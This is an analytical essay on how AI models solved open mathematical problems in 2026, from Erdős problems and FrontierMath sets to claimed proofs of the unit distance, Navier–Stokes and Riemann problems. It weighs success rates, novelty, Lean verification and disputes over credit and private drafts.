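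The software engineer Neel Somani pasted a problem into ChatGPT and got a full solution after 15 minutes. While working, the model found a 2013 forum post in which the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies solved a similar problem. The model's proof differed from Elkies's in important ways and solved more of Erdős's version.

Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for four other solutions from this period and worked on the sweep, stresses that these also closely follow earlier human arguments. GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs for Problems 401, 728 and 729 seem to draw on work by Carl Pomerance, and its proof for Problem 205 resembles a rough argument that someone had posted on the problem's discussion page. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that people generally regard the January results as low-hanging fruit.

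All this fits template retrieval quite well, since by most accounts these problems could be solved by routine methods that nobody had tried. It fits verbatim recall less well, because even a close adaptation of Pomerance's method is not a stored answer.

Tao set up a public wiki to track AI's contributions to the list. Its last update covers results up to 30 June 2026, and *From Solvers to Research* counts the problems in each category.

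| AI's contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| Mostly on its own, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| Mostly on its own, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
| Mostly on its own, building on work known beforehand | 37 |
| Together with people who contributed significantly | 116 |
| Searching the literature | 77 |

These counts are not success rates, because the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried without result, its entries include partial and even incorrect solutions, and a problem can appear in more than one row. But they do allow a rough estimate of how often a seemingly new answer has a precedent. The first two rows cover problems for which nobody knew of comparable work when the AI produced its answer. Such work later surfaced for 24 of these 81 problems, or about 30%, and that share can only rise as people keep looking.

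The same caution applies to collections of papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys open problems that papers report solving with substantial use of AI, and warns against reading its table as a definitive count. Many of the table's entries come from the Erdős list.

### Epoch AI's two sets of unsolved problems

Epoch AI saw hints of something new in the early Erdős results but found them hard to interpret. When it launched *FrontierMath*: Open Problems, it asked whether the solved Erdős problems were mathematically significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. The new set therefore ranks its problems by significance, based on mathematicians' opinions, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The set began with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by September 2026.

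An unsolved problem has no answer key, so each problem asks for an object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. The first problem AI solved, ranked "moderately interesting", concerns hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points in which certain groups of points are marked. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point belongs to at least one group and, for any selection of groups, at most n points each belong to exactly one selected group.

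For n = 2, one example has three points, with each of the three pairs marked as a group. If we choose one pair, two points lie in exactly one chosen pair. If we choose two pairs, they share a point, and the other two points each lie in exactly one. If we choose all three, every point lies in two. So H(2) is at least 3. For larger n, mathematicians had a construction that gave a lower bound on H(n), and GPT-5.4 raised that bound by a constant factor. This is real progress on an unsolved question, although improving someone else's construction is a fairly natural task for a system that recombines known ideas.

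The format excludes most open problems, because they ask for a proof of a general statement and so give a program no object to check. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. Epoch also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, in which case a perfect solver would score only 60% to 90%.

Adamczewski and Bloom required proofs in Lean for a second set, FrontierMath Erdős. A model can succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

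Two successes out of 68 is 2.9%, but with so few successes the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%. The set is also harder than a random sample of famous Erdős problems would have been a year earlier, because AI had already solved some of the best known, including the unit distance conjecture.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts and more money. It settled three more conjectures, for a total of five, at a cost of over $220,000. Two of the five were settled on every attempt, six out of six for one and four out of four for the other. Astra made 172 further attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures without settling any. Its success evidently depends much more on the problem than on the luck of a particular attempt. But it proved two conjectures in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt on a small budget somewhat understates what it can do.

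One of the five, Problem 1, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest member can be below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, so the answer is no.

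Bloom chose the problems expecting that a solution to any of them would probably contain important new ideas. He and Adamczewski do not claim that these five solutions do. They point out that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell such a change from an important new idea.

They also describe an earlier search in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a Lean-based system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It settled nine, or 2.5%, but some of these were variants or parts of a problem, and the system unambiguously solved only four problems. A success rate can therefore fall by more than half depending on what counts as a solution, even when Lean has checked every proof.

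### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger, with 722 papers by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups. This time OpenAI also said that it had tried about 4,000 problems. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Scientific American, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), reported that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt.

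Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The shares below are of the 372 groups, except those for the Lean proofs and the corrections.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fully solved | about 234 | 63% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% |
| Solved by a counterexample | 78 | 21% |
| Complete Lean proof | 300 | 42% of papers |
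| Withdrawn | 3 papers | 0.4% of papers |
| Repaired | 14 papers | 1.9% of papers |

These figures agree with OpenAI's repository. The survey *From Solvers to Research* counted 719 manuscripts in 372 groups in the 12 October version. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the original 722. All three depended on a construction with the same sign error.

Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formal Lean proofs of 300 main results and gets 42% by dividing by the 719 papers. The share of the 372 groups could be as high as 81% if each proof belonged to a different group. A formal proof does not always cover everything in its group. In one group about the volumes of convex shapes, for instance, the Lean code proves the geometric inequalities but not the related inequalities for functions.

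The corrections are weak evidence of the final error rate, because specialists had had only a few days to read the papers. Errors can also spread from one result to another. For example, the release's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results in the release. But an error in a 62-page proof can often be repaired, and Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in research mathematics.

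Counterexamples account for only about a fifth of the groups. A program can sometimes find one by trying many candidates, which would make it weaker evidence of reasoning. Most of the other results are general proofs, which require an argument however many candidates a program tries.

### Success rates of 9.3%, 5.9% and 45%

If every group counts as a success, the model's success rate is

372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%

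If only full solutions count, it is

234 ÷ 4,000 = 5.9%

Both figures are approximate, partly because OpenAI rounded the number of problems. OpenAI also selected the results and combined related ones into groups, so one group may cover several problems, and the model may have produced correct results that OpenAI left out. For this reason, *From Solvers to Research* cautions against treating either the groups or the papers as a benchmark score.

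Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. At that rate the model would have solved about 1,800 of the 4,000 problems, nearly five times the number of groups. Combining related results could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. An easier set of problems, more computing power per problem or a looser definition of success could account for the rest. The lower figures are safer to use because anyone can inspect the results behind them.

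The 4,000 problems evidently varied in importance. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs in the release for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is at least 18%, about twice the overall rate. The models' ranking may be unreliable, and OpenAI may have been more inclined to publish results on important problems. Even so, these results differ sharply from Aletheia's sweep ten months earlier, in which AI solved four Erdős problems that hardly anyone had worked on.

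### Why a search cannot prove that an answer is new

A literature search can find an earlier solution but can't rule one out, because the solution may use different terms or follow from a more general theorem published without mention of the special case. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, but the paper's authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. An example that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves Problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later.

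In the sweep, Feng and colleagues found earlier solutions to nine of their 13 problems. If their search caught 80% of the earlier solutions that exist (an invented figure), there would be about 11 in total, so about two of the four "new" solutions would also be in print somewhere. The researchers find it plausible that people discovered all the apparently new answers years ago and never thought them worth publishing.

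Computers can search more thoroughly than people, but they can still miss earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* describes PriorProof, which checks whether the techniques in a proof already occur in a dated collection of formal proofs. That collection covers only a small part of mathematics, so a technique missing from it may still be decades old.

Undiscovered precedents are unlikely to change the overall conclusion about the October release. Even if only four in 13 of its 372 results were new, as in the sweep, there would be about 114 new results. The true share is probably higher, because specialists have searched the literature on prominent problems far more carefully than on forgotten ones. Verbatim recall could explain the release only if nearly all 372 results had been in print without the specialists' knowledge.

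### What a low success rate says about retrieval

A success rate below 10% is, by itself, weak support for the skeptics. Some open problems have no proof that anyone could find with present methods, and professional mathematicians also fail on nearly all open problems. A model limited to known templates would fail most of the list, but so would one that could recombine methods freely or invent new ones.

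The success rate also depends on how much time and how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI's model spent only about three hours per result on average, and Astra settled more of Bloom's conjectures when it had more attempts. A person who spent only an afternoon on each open problem would also solve few of them.

Which problems a model solves is more informative. If models only retrieve templates, they should succeed mainly on problems where nobody has seriously tried the standard methods. The sweep and the January solutions fit that prediction closely, and there the skeptics had a good case. The results on Bloom's 68 conjectures fit it much less well. Astra settled only five, but most of the 68 had received a great deal of attention in recent decades, so specialists had had time to try the obvious methods on them. To explain those five by template retrieval, a skeptic has to suppose that the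 right template was available and specialists had overlooked it.

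## Famous open problems solved in 2026 and disputes over their origin

The conjectures in Bloom's set had received a good deal of attention, but in 2026 AI also settled problems that nearly everyone in a field had tried. Two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. People have argued about unpublished drafts, missing citations and how much an expert guided the model, since a published solution to either problem would probably have been noticed.

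### The unit distance problem

Mathematicians write u(n) for the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly distance 1 apart among n points on a flat surface. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how fast u(n) grows. A row of n points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n (OpenAI, 2026).

Erdős did better by counting longer distances in the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, which makes about 8n pairs. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 turns all of these distances into 1. By using larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, Erdős reached

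u(n) ≥ n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the true exponent also tends to 1. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that u(n) is at most a constant times n^(4/3). Neither bound had changed much since.

The unit distance problem was well known, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues describe in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The combinatorialist Noga Alon believes everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, and Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof. On 16 April 2026 Bloom put it on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy.

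On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the guaranteed number of unit distances per point doubles only when n grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. But any fixed δ above zero contradicts the conjecture, which says that the exponent's excess over 1 must shrink to zero as n grows.

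### How the counterexample works

The nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* gave a shorter version of the model's proof. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. In this number system some primes split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives, for example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, both at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices. Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes.
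2. The new proof keeps the prime fixed and enlarges the number system. A number field consists of the fractions together with the roots of some polynomial and everything that arithmetic can make from them. In suitable large fields, the single prime 101 splits into m pairs of factors, where m grows with the field. If the proof also uses powers of these factors, each pair can offer k + 1 options, which makes (k + 1)^m combinations.
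3. In such fields the factors may be "ideals", which multiply like numbers but need not be numbers. Ideals fall into a limited number of classes, and the ratio of two in the same class does correspond to a number. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least (k + 1)^m combinations divided by the number of classes. Each of these gives a number, and dividing that number by its complex conjugate gives one of length exactly 1. All the results share a denominator that does not grow with m.
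4. Every number in the field has m coordinates, each of them a complex number. In the fields used here, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Now collect the numbers with the shared denominator whose coordinates all lie within some distance R of a chosen centre. Any number within R − 1 of the centre stays in the collection after the addition of a unit-length number from step 3, so it has a partner for each of those numbers.
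5. Keep just one coordinate of every number in the collection. This turns the numbers into points in the plane. Different numbers give different points, and partners are still 1 apart. There are at most Aᵐ points and, counting each pair twice, at least Bᵐ unit distances, where A and B do not depend on m. If k is large enough, B is greater than A, and the number of unit distances grows at least like the number of points raised to the fixed power log B ÷ log A, which is greater than 1.

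The last step needs ever larger fields in which neither the number of classes nor the spacing between the field's whole numbers grows too fast. These fields come from a tower in which each field contains the one before. The tower's symmetries form a group, and a 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich shows that a group of this type with d generators and at most d²/4 relations must be infinite. The example in the *Remarks* has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, under the limit of 6.25, so its tower is infinite.

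That example is meant only to prove existence, not to give a good exponent. It requires about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ options for each pair of factors, and the exponent is roughly 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

### Known tools and missing citations

Nearly all of these tools were already in print. The pigeonhole argument resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown in 2021 how to make infinitely many primes split throughout such a tower. Other mathematicians had used the towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions. But nobody had let the degree of the field, a measure of its size, go to infinity in a problem about points in the plane.

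Sawin gives a good reason why people missed this. Using more and more primes with any one fixed field gives Erdős's old bound, so nothing in the calculation suggests that a larger field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow but was put off by how hard such a construction is to control.

People contributed little to finding the proof. OpenAI says that it used a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the writing. People later simplified the proof. The model had used many primes, so it had to balance their number against the size of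 the field, but Sawin saw that one prime was enough.

People also checked the argument. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of these towers, about it, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang, another of the nine, points out that fewer people might have been willing to read a longer argument.

Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas that had already been published. When human authors omit such a citation, colleagues assume that they did not know the work, but they cannot assume this of a model that has probably trained on it. OpenAI released an abridged reasoning trace, and Wang thinks it likely shows that the model used the papers of Hajir and his co-authors. Those papers are public, so anyone can compare them with the proof.

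### Navier–Stokes: blowup with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + F

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side is the sum of friction from the fluid's viscosity ν, the push from pressure differences, and any outside force F. A further condition keeps the fluid from being compressed. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so or can reach infinite speed at some moment, which mathematicians call blowup. Under the official wording, a blowup with an outside force also counts if the force is smooth.

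Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups with a force. As Tao (2026) explains, they start with a known flow and add a small, localized ripple of much higher frequency. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, and then they add a finer one. The ripples barely affect the slower flow, which keeps each stage manageable. But the force they needed was not smooth.

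On 7 September 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that they had made the method work with a smooth force for the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity) and two related systems. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, says the work builds on that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. AI contributed heavily to the arguments, and the results have Lean proofs.

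The next day, OpenAI announced that its own internal model had proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, with a smooth force (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI had the proof certified in Lean. But according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't put the theorem in doubt, because Lean checks only the formal proof, but readers who want to learn from the written argument can't rely on the Lean check to show that it is correct.

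On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for Euler. This is stronger than OpenAI's result because the fluid has to reach infinite speed without being pushed. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the day's announcements by how well people had digested them and put Euler first, with a readable proof and a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes proof also has a computer-checkable version, but Torres describes its written version as incomplete.

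### Buckmaster's complaint and OpenAI's denial

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the Navier–Stokes problem only after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. By his account, the two had spent most of a year on the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa approach, using several models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a proof for the Euler equations on 15 August, and it passed Lean's check on 22 August. On 3 September, with rumours spreading, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI researchers told him about their own result.

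He says they first told him that the model had received only the problem statement. He says he then learned during the conversation that a team had worked on the problem, that it had given the model easier problems first, including Euler, and that the first prompt was only a few days old. All of his drafts had gone into Codex, so he asked whether the model had trained on them, and he says he got no answer. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone of it.

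Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies the allegations. According to Live Science, the company says that it did not see the unpublished work and that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

Buckmaster argues in part that hardly anyone else was trying to use a smooth force. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the official problem explicitly allows a smooth force, and a force gives the solver more freedom, so a team looking for a blowup had good reason to try one. The timing is harder to explain as coincidence, if his account of it is right. But it would show only that OpenAI had learned that the problem might be within reach, not that the model had seen a draft.

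Neither side disputes that the September results owe much to people outside both companies. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains it plainly in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the gap between these two counts up to any number n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line.

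Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the gap becomes small relative to the number of primes. By October 2026, AI had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, which limits the gap to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10¹⁶, that limit is roughly 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. As late as August, when Claude proved a different result about the zeros, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution.

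On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

The argument comes from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous statement about curves over finite number systems. To show that such a curve has few points, Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point of the curve, the curve has at most 100 points.

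Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group to another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X.

### Months of guidance from one expert

Alpöge describes his own contribution in a note that *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He writes that he had Claude work with him to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting. He says he then guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem, and that Claude far outpaced him from there.

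Torres summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of repeated, expert-guided attempts with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The note also includes a timeline of the final advances, covering the 41 days from 6 October to 16 November. The first entry is a result OpenAI had announced, related to Stepanov's method, so at least one of the ideas came from a rival company's AI.

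All of this comes from Alpöge, who had good reason to credit his employer's product generously, but also had reason to claim the best ideas for himself. His account resembles the unit distance case in that a model took a construction much further than people had been willing to. But it doesn't show what Claude would have done without him. A number theorist who picks the right simplified setting may have done the hardest part, or may have only saved some computing time.

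### Checking 17 million lines

Within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers had answered four questions about the code:

- **Is the formal statement the right one?** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
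- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own checker and several others accepted it. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo rebuilt everything separately. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that an independent checker examined all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors. Aaronson worries about past bugs in Lean, but notes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

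A proof of this size would have been hard to produce a few months earlier. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days in September to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal code, but could do it in 30 hours by November.

Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the proof, and that a version in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Six checkers accepted it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

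Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) argues that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but that a proof can now exist without that understanding. Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf, then conceded that this made Alpöge sound too passive and that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

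This view of publication seems better, since withholding a correct proof would have helped nobody. But as Calegari admits, it does not settle the question of credit.

### Alessandro Masullo's draft

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft of Alessandro Masullo's proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo is a former student of Conrad's. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the proof was produced entirely without AI and that Conrad had been examining it for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it.

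According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they found in the 940-page draft with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. Persiflage gives little weight to the AI objections, because ChatGPT often presents an easily fixed error as a serious one. But Persiflage doubts the proof for other reasons and thinks Vakil should not have lent it his authority.

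The two announcements are separate claims, though newspapers presented them as a contest between people and machines. Only Alpöge's has passed a formal check. Masullo's draft existed in private for months, but its argument is completely different from Claude's proof, so it is not a plausible source. If someone repairs Masullo's argument, it will show that people could have reached the same theorem without AI.

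### Other results of 2026

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count the famous ones solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 there were about three a year, none solved with a language model. In 2026 there were 13, all solved with AI, though three of those were not yet on Wikipedia's list and one is a candidate theory in physics. The table gives some of the year's other results, including two that came after Pagel's count.

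| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Jacobian conjecture | False | Alpöge, with AI |
| August | Ten open problems, including whether every group is sofic | All ten solved; a non-sofic group exists | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Whether quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions | Yes | OpenAI |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | The answer is no | Anthropic's Claude |
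| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | False | OpenAI |

The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain measure of local stretching is the same nonzero number everywhere. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) calls whether a non-sofic group exists one of the most important open questions in group theory, judging by talks he had attended. Another of the ten August results concerns how many people a party needs to guarantee that some three all have the same kind of relationship with one another, when each pair has one of k kinds. OpenAI's model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in k.

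Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's computer-checked proof that the theory exists settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), a committee of five outside experts, accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. Wood had made the same complaint about the unit distance paper five months earlier.

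The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. Claude's counterexample takes five pages, according to a December 2026 article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, and a formal version has passed computer checks. OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported in December 2026 that the main result has a Lean proof.

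### Private work and the records that could reveal it

If no solution had been published, a model cannot have reproduced one, but its answer may still depend on private work. A user may paste a draft into a company's coding tool, a researcher may hear what a rival has achieved, or an expert may put their own idea into a prompt. Contamination by a private draft is harder to detect than contamination by published work because outsiders cannot search for the draft.

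Even if OpenAI's model had used Alpöge and Buckmaster's drafts, it could not have copied its Navier–Stokes solution from them, because the proofs they had finished by September were for the Euler equations and two other systems. The drafts could have given the model a method, but it would still have had to extend that method to a fluid with viscosity. Its result would then be much better evidence that it can adapt a method than that it can find one.

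Even a rumour that contains no mathematics can help. In the *Remarks*, Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but it is worth more than one bit when almost everyone believes the conjecture. News that someone has made a smooth force work for the Euler equations would be a similar hint.

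A dispute like Buckmaster's turns on several separate facts, and different records would establish them.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the drafts enter the training data? | A dated inventory of the data, and the date on which training ended |
| Did the model or an employee look them up? | Access logs for the stored sessions |
| What did people tell the model? | Every prompt in order, including those for easier problems and failed attempts |
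| What did those people know at the time? | Dated internal messages |
| What did the other side have, and when? | Time-stamped drafts and Lean files |

The complainant controls only the last of these. Mathematicians can deposit an encrypted copy of a proof before they discuss it, as First Proof's organizers did with their answers. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who had been working on a shorter version of the Riemann proof when Anthropic posted its own, published everything he had at once (Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*). That established his priority but meant releasing unfinished work.

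The company holds the rest, and much of it is confidential, so an outside auditor would probably have to inspect it. Some disclosure takes very little effort, though. On the first page of its August paper about the zeta function, Anthropic named the person who posed the problem and guided Claude, and the two mathematicians who studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. An appendix describes how the discovery was made.

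OpenAI could take a model whose training ended before Buckmaster and Alpöge began their project, give it only the official problem statement, and see whether it finds a blowup. If it did, that would show that a model can do so without their work, which no log can show. Failure would prove little, because an older model may be weaker and the original search used thousands of agents. Such an experiment is realistic, since OpenAI reran its models on the unit distance problem with varying amounts of computing power after that result. In that case, however, nobody had accused the company of using private work.

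## How mathematicians and skeptics judge the results

Logs and dated drafts can show where a solution came from, and Lean can verify that it is correct, but only people who know the field can judge whether its ideas are new. They do this by reading the proof and comparing it with earlier work. The evidence on the two weaker versions of the skeptics' claim, that models only recombine known methods and that they cannot produce conceptual novelty, is therefore mostly expert opinion.

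### How specialists judge originality

A specialist checks whether each step in a proof is standard and, if not, whether something similar exists elsewhere. Human authors are supposed to do most of this sorting themselves. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), Sophie Huiberts writes that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Huiberts complains that OpenAI's October papers lack proper attribution, which leaves the sorting to the reader.

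Many mathematicians reacted before they had time to study the proofs. For Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the hosts of a mathematics blog began collecting colleagues' "gut feeling" two days after the release. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Henry Wilton cared about more than a dozen of the solved problems but had not yet read any of the papers in detail. He expected checking and digesting them to take months. These reactions are good evidence that the problems were hard, but almost no evidence about whether the proofs contain new ideas.

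Even careful readers can overestimate or underestimate how new an idea is. They may think it is new because it comes from a field they don't know, or find every step obvious once someone has written it down and forget that nobody had taken it before. The tools for the unit distance problem had been in print for years, yet Tsimerman, who knew them, had abandoned the approach that worked.

Self-interest can also distort how people judge the results. Xiaolei Wu, whose own field had almost all its major open problems solved on 6 October, noticed that some people were still calling the solved problems in their fields unimportant. Employees of AI companies have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate the importance of the results.

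### Verdicts on particular proofs

Specialists have studied the quasi-Riemann proof more closely than most of the October results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that after about two weeks they had found no new concepts in the proof, though mathematicians had long expected such a theorem to need them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered some of the techniques it uses, so they were well placed to recognize borrowed ideas, but they may also have been a little inclined to see them.

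Leech and colleagues reached a similar verdict. According to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a type of counting tool in number theory.

This is the best support for the recombination view from any famous result, but it also shows that recombining known ideas can achieve more than number theorists believed. Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called the theorem one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Because experts thought known ideas were not enough to prove it, anyone who believed before October that models could only recombine such ideas would have expected them to fall well short.

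The model's October solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions also avoided the expected route, which was to use a formula of the required kind to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the problem had stayed open because nobody could find such a formula.

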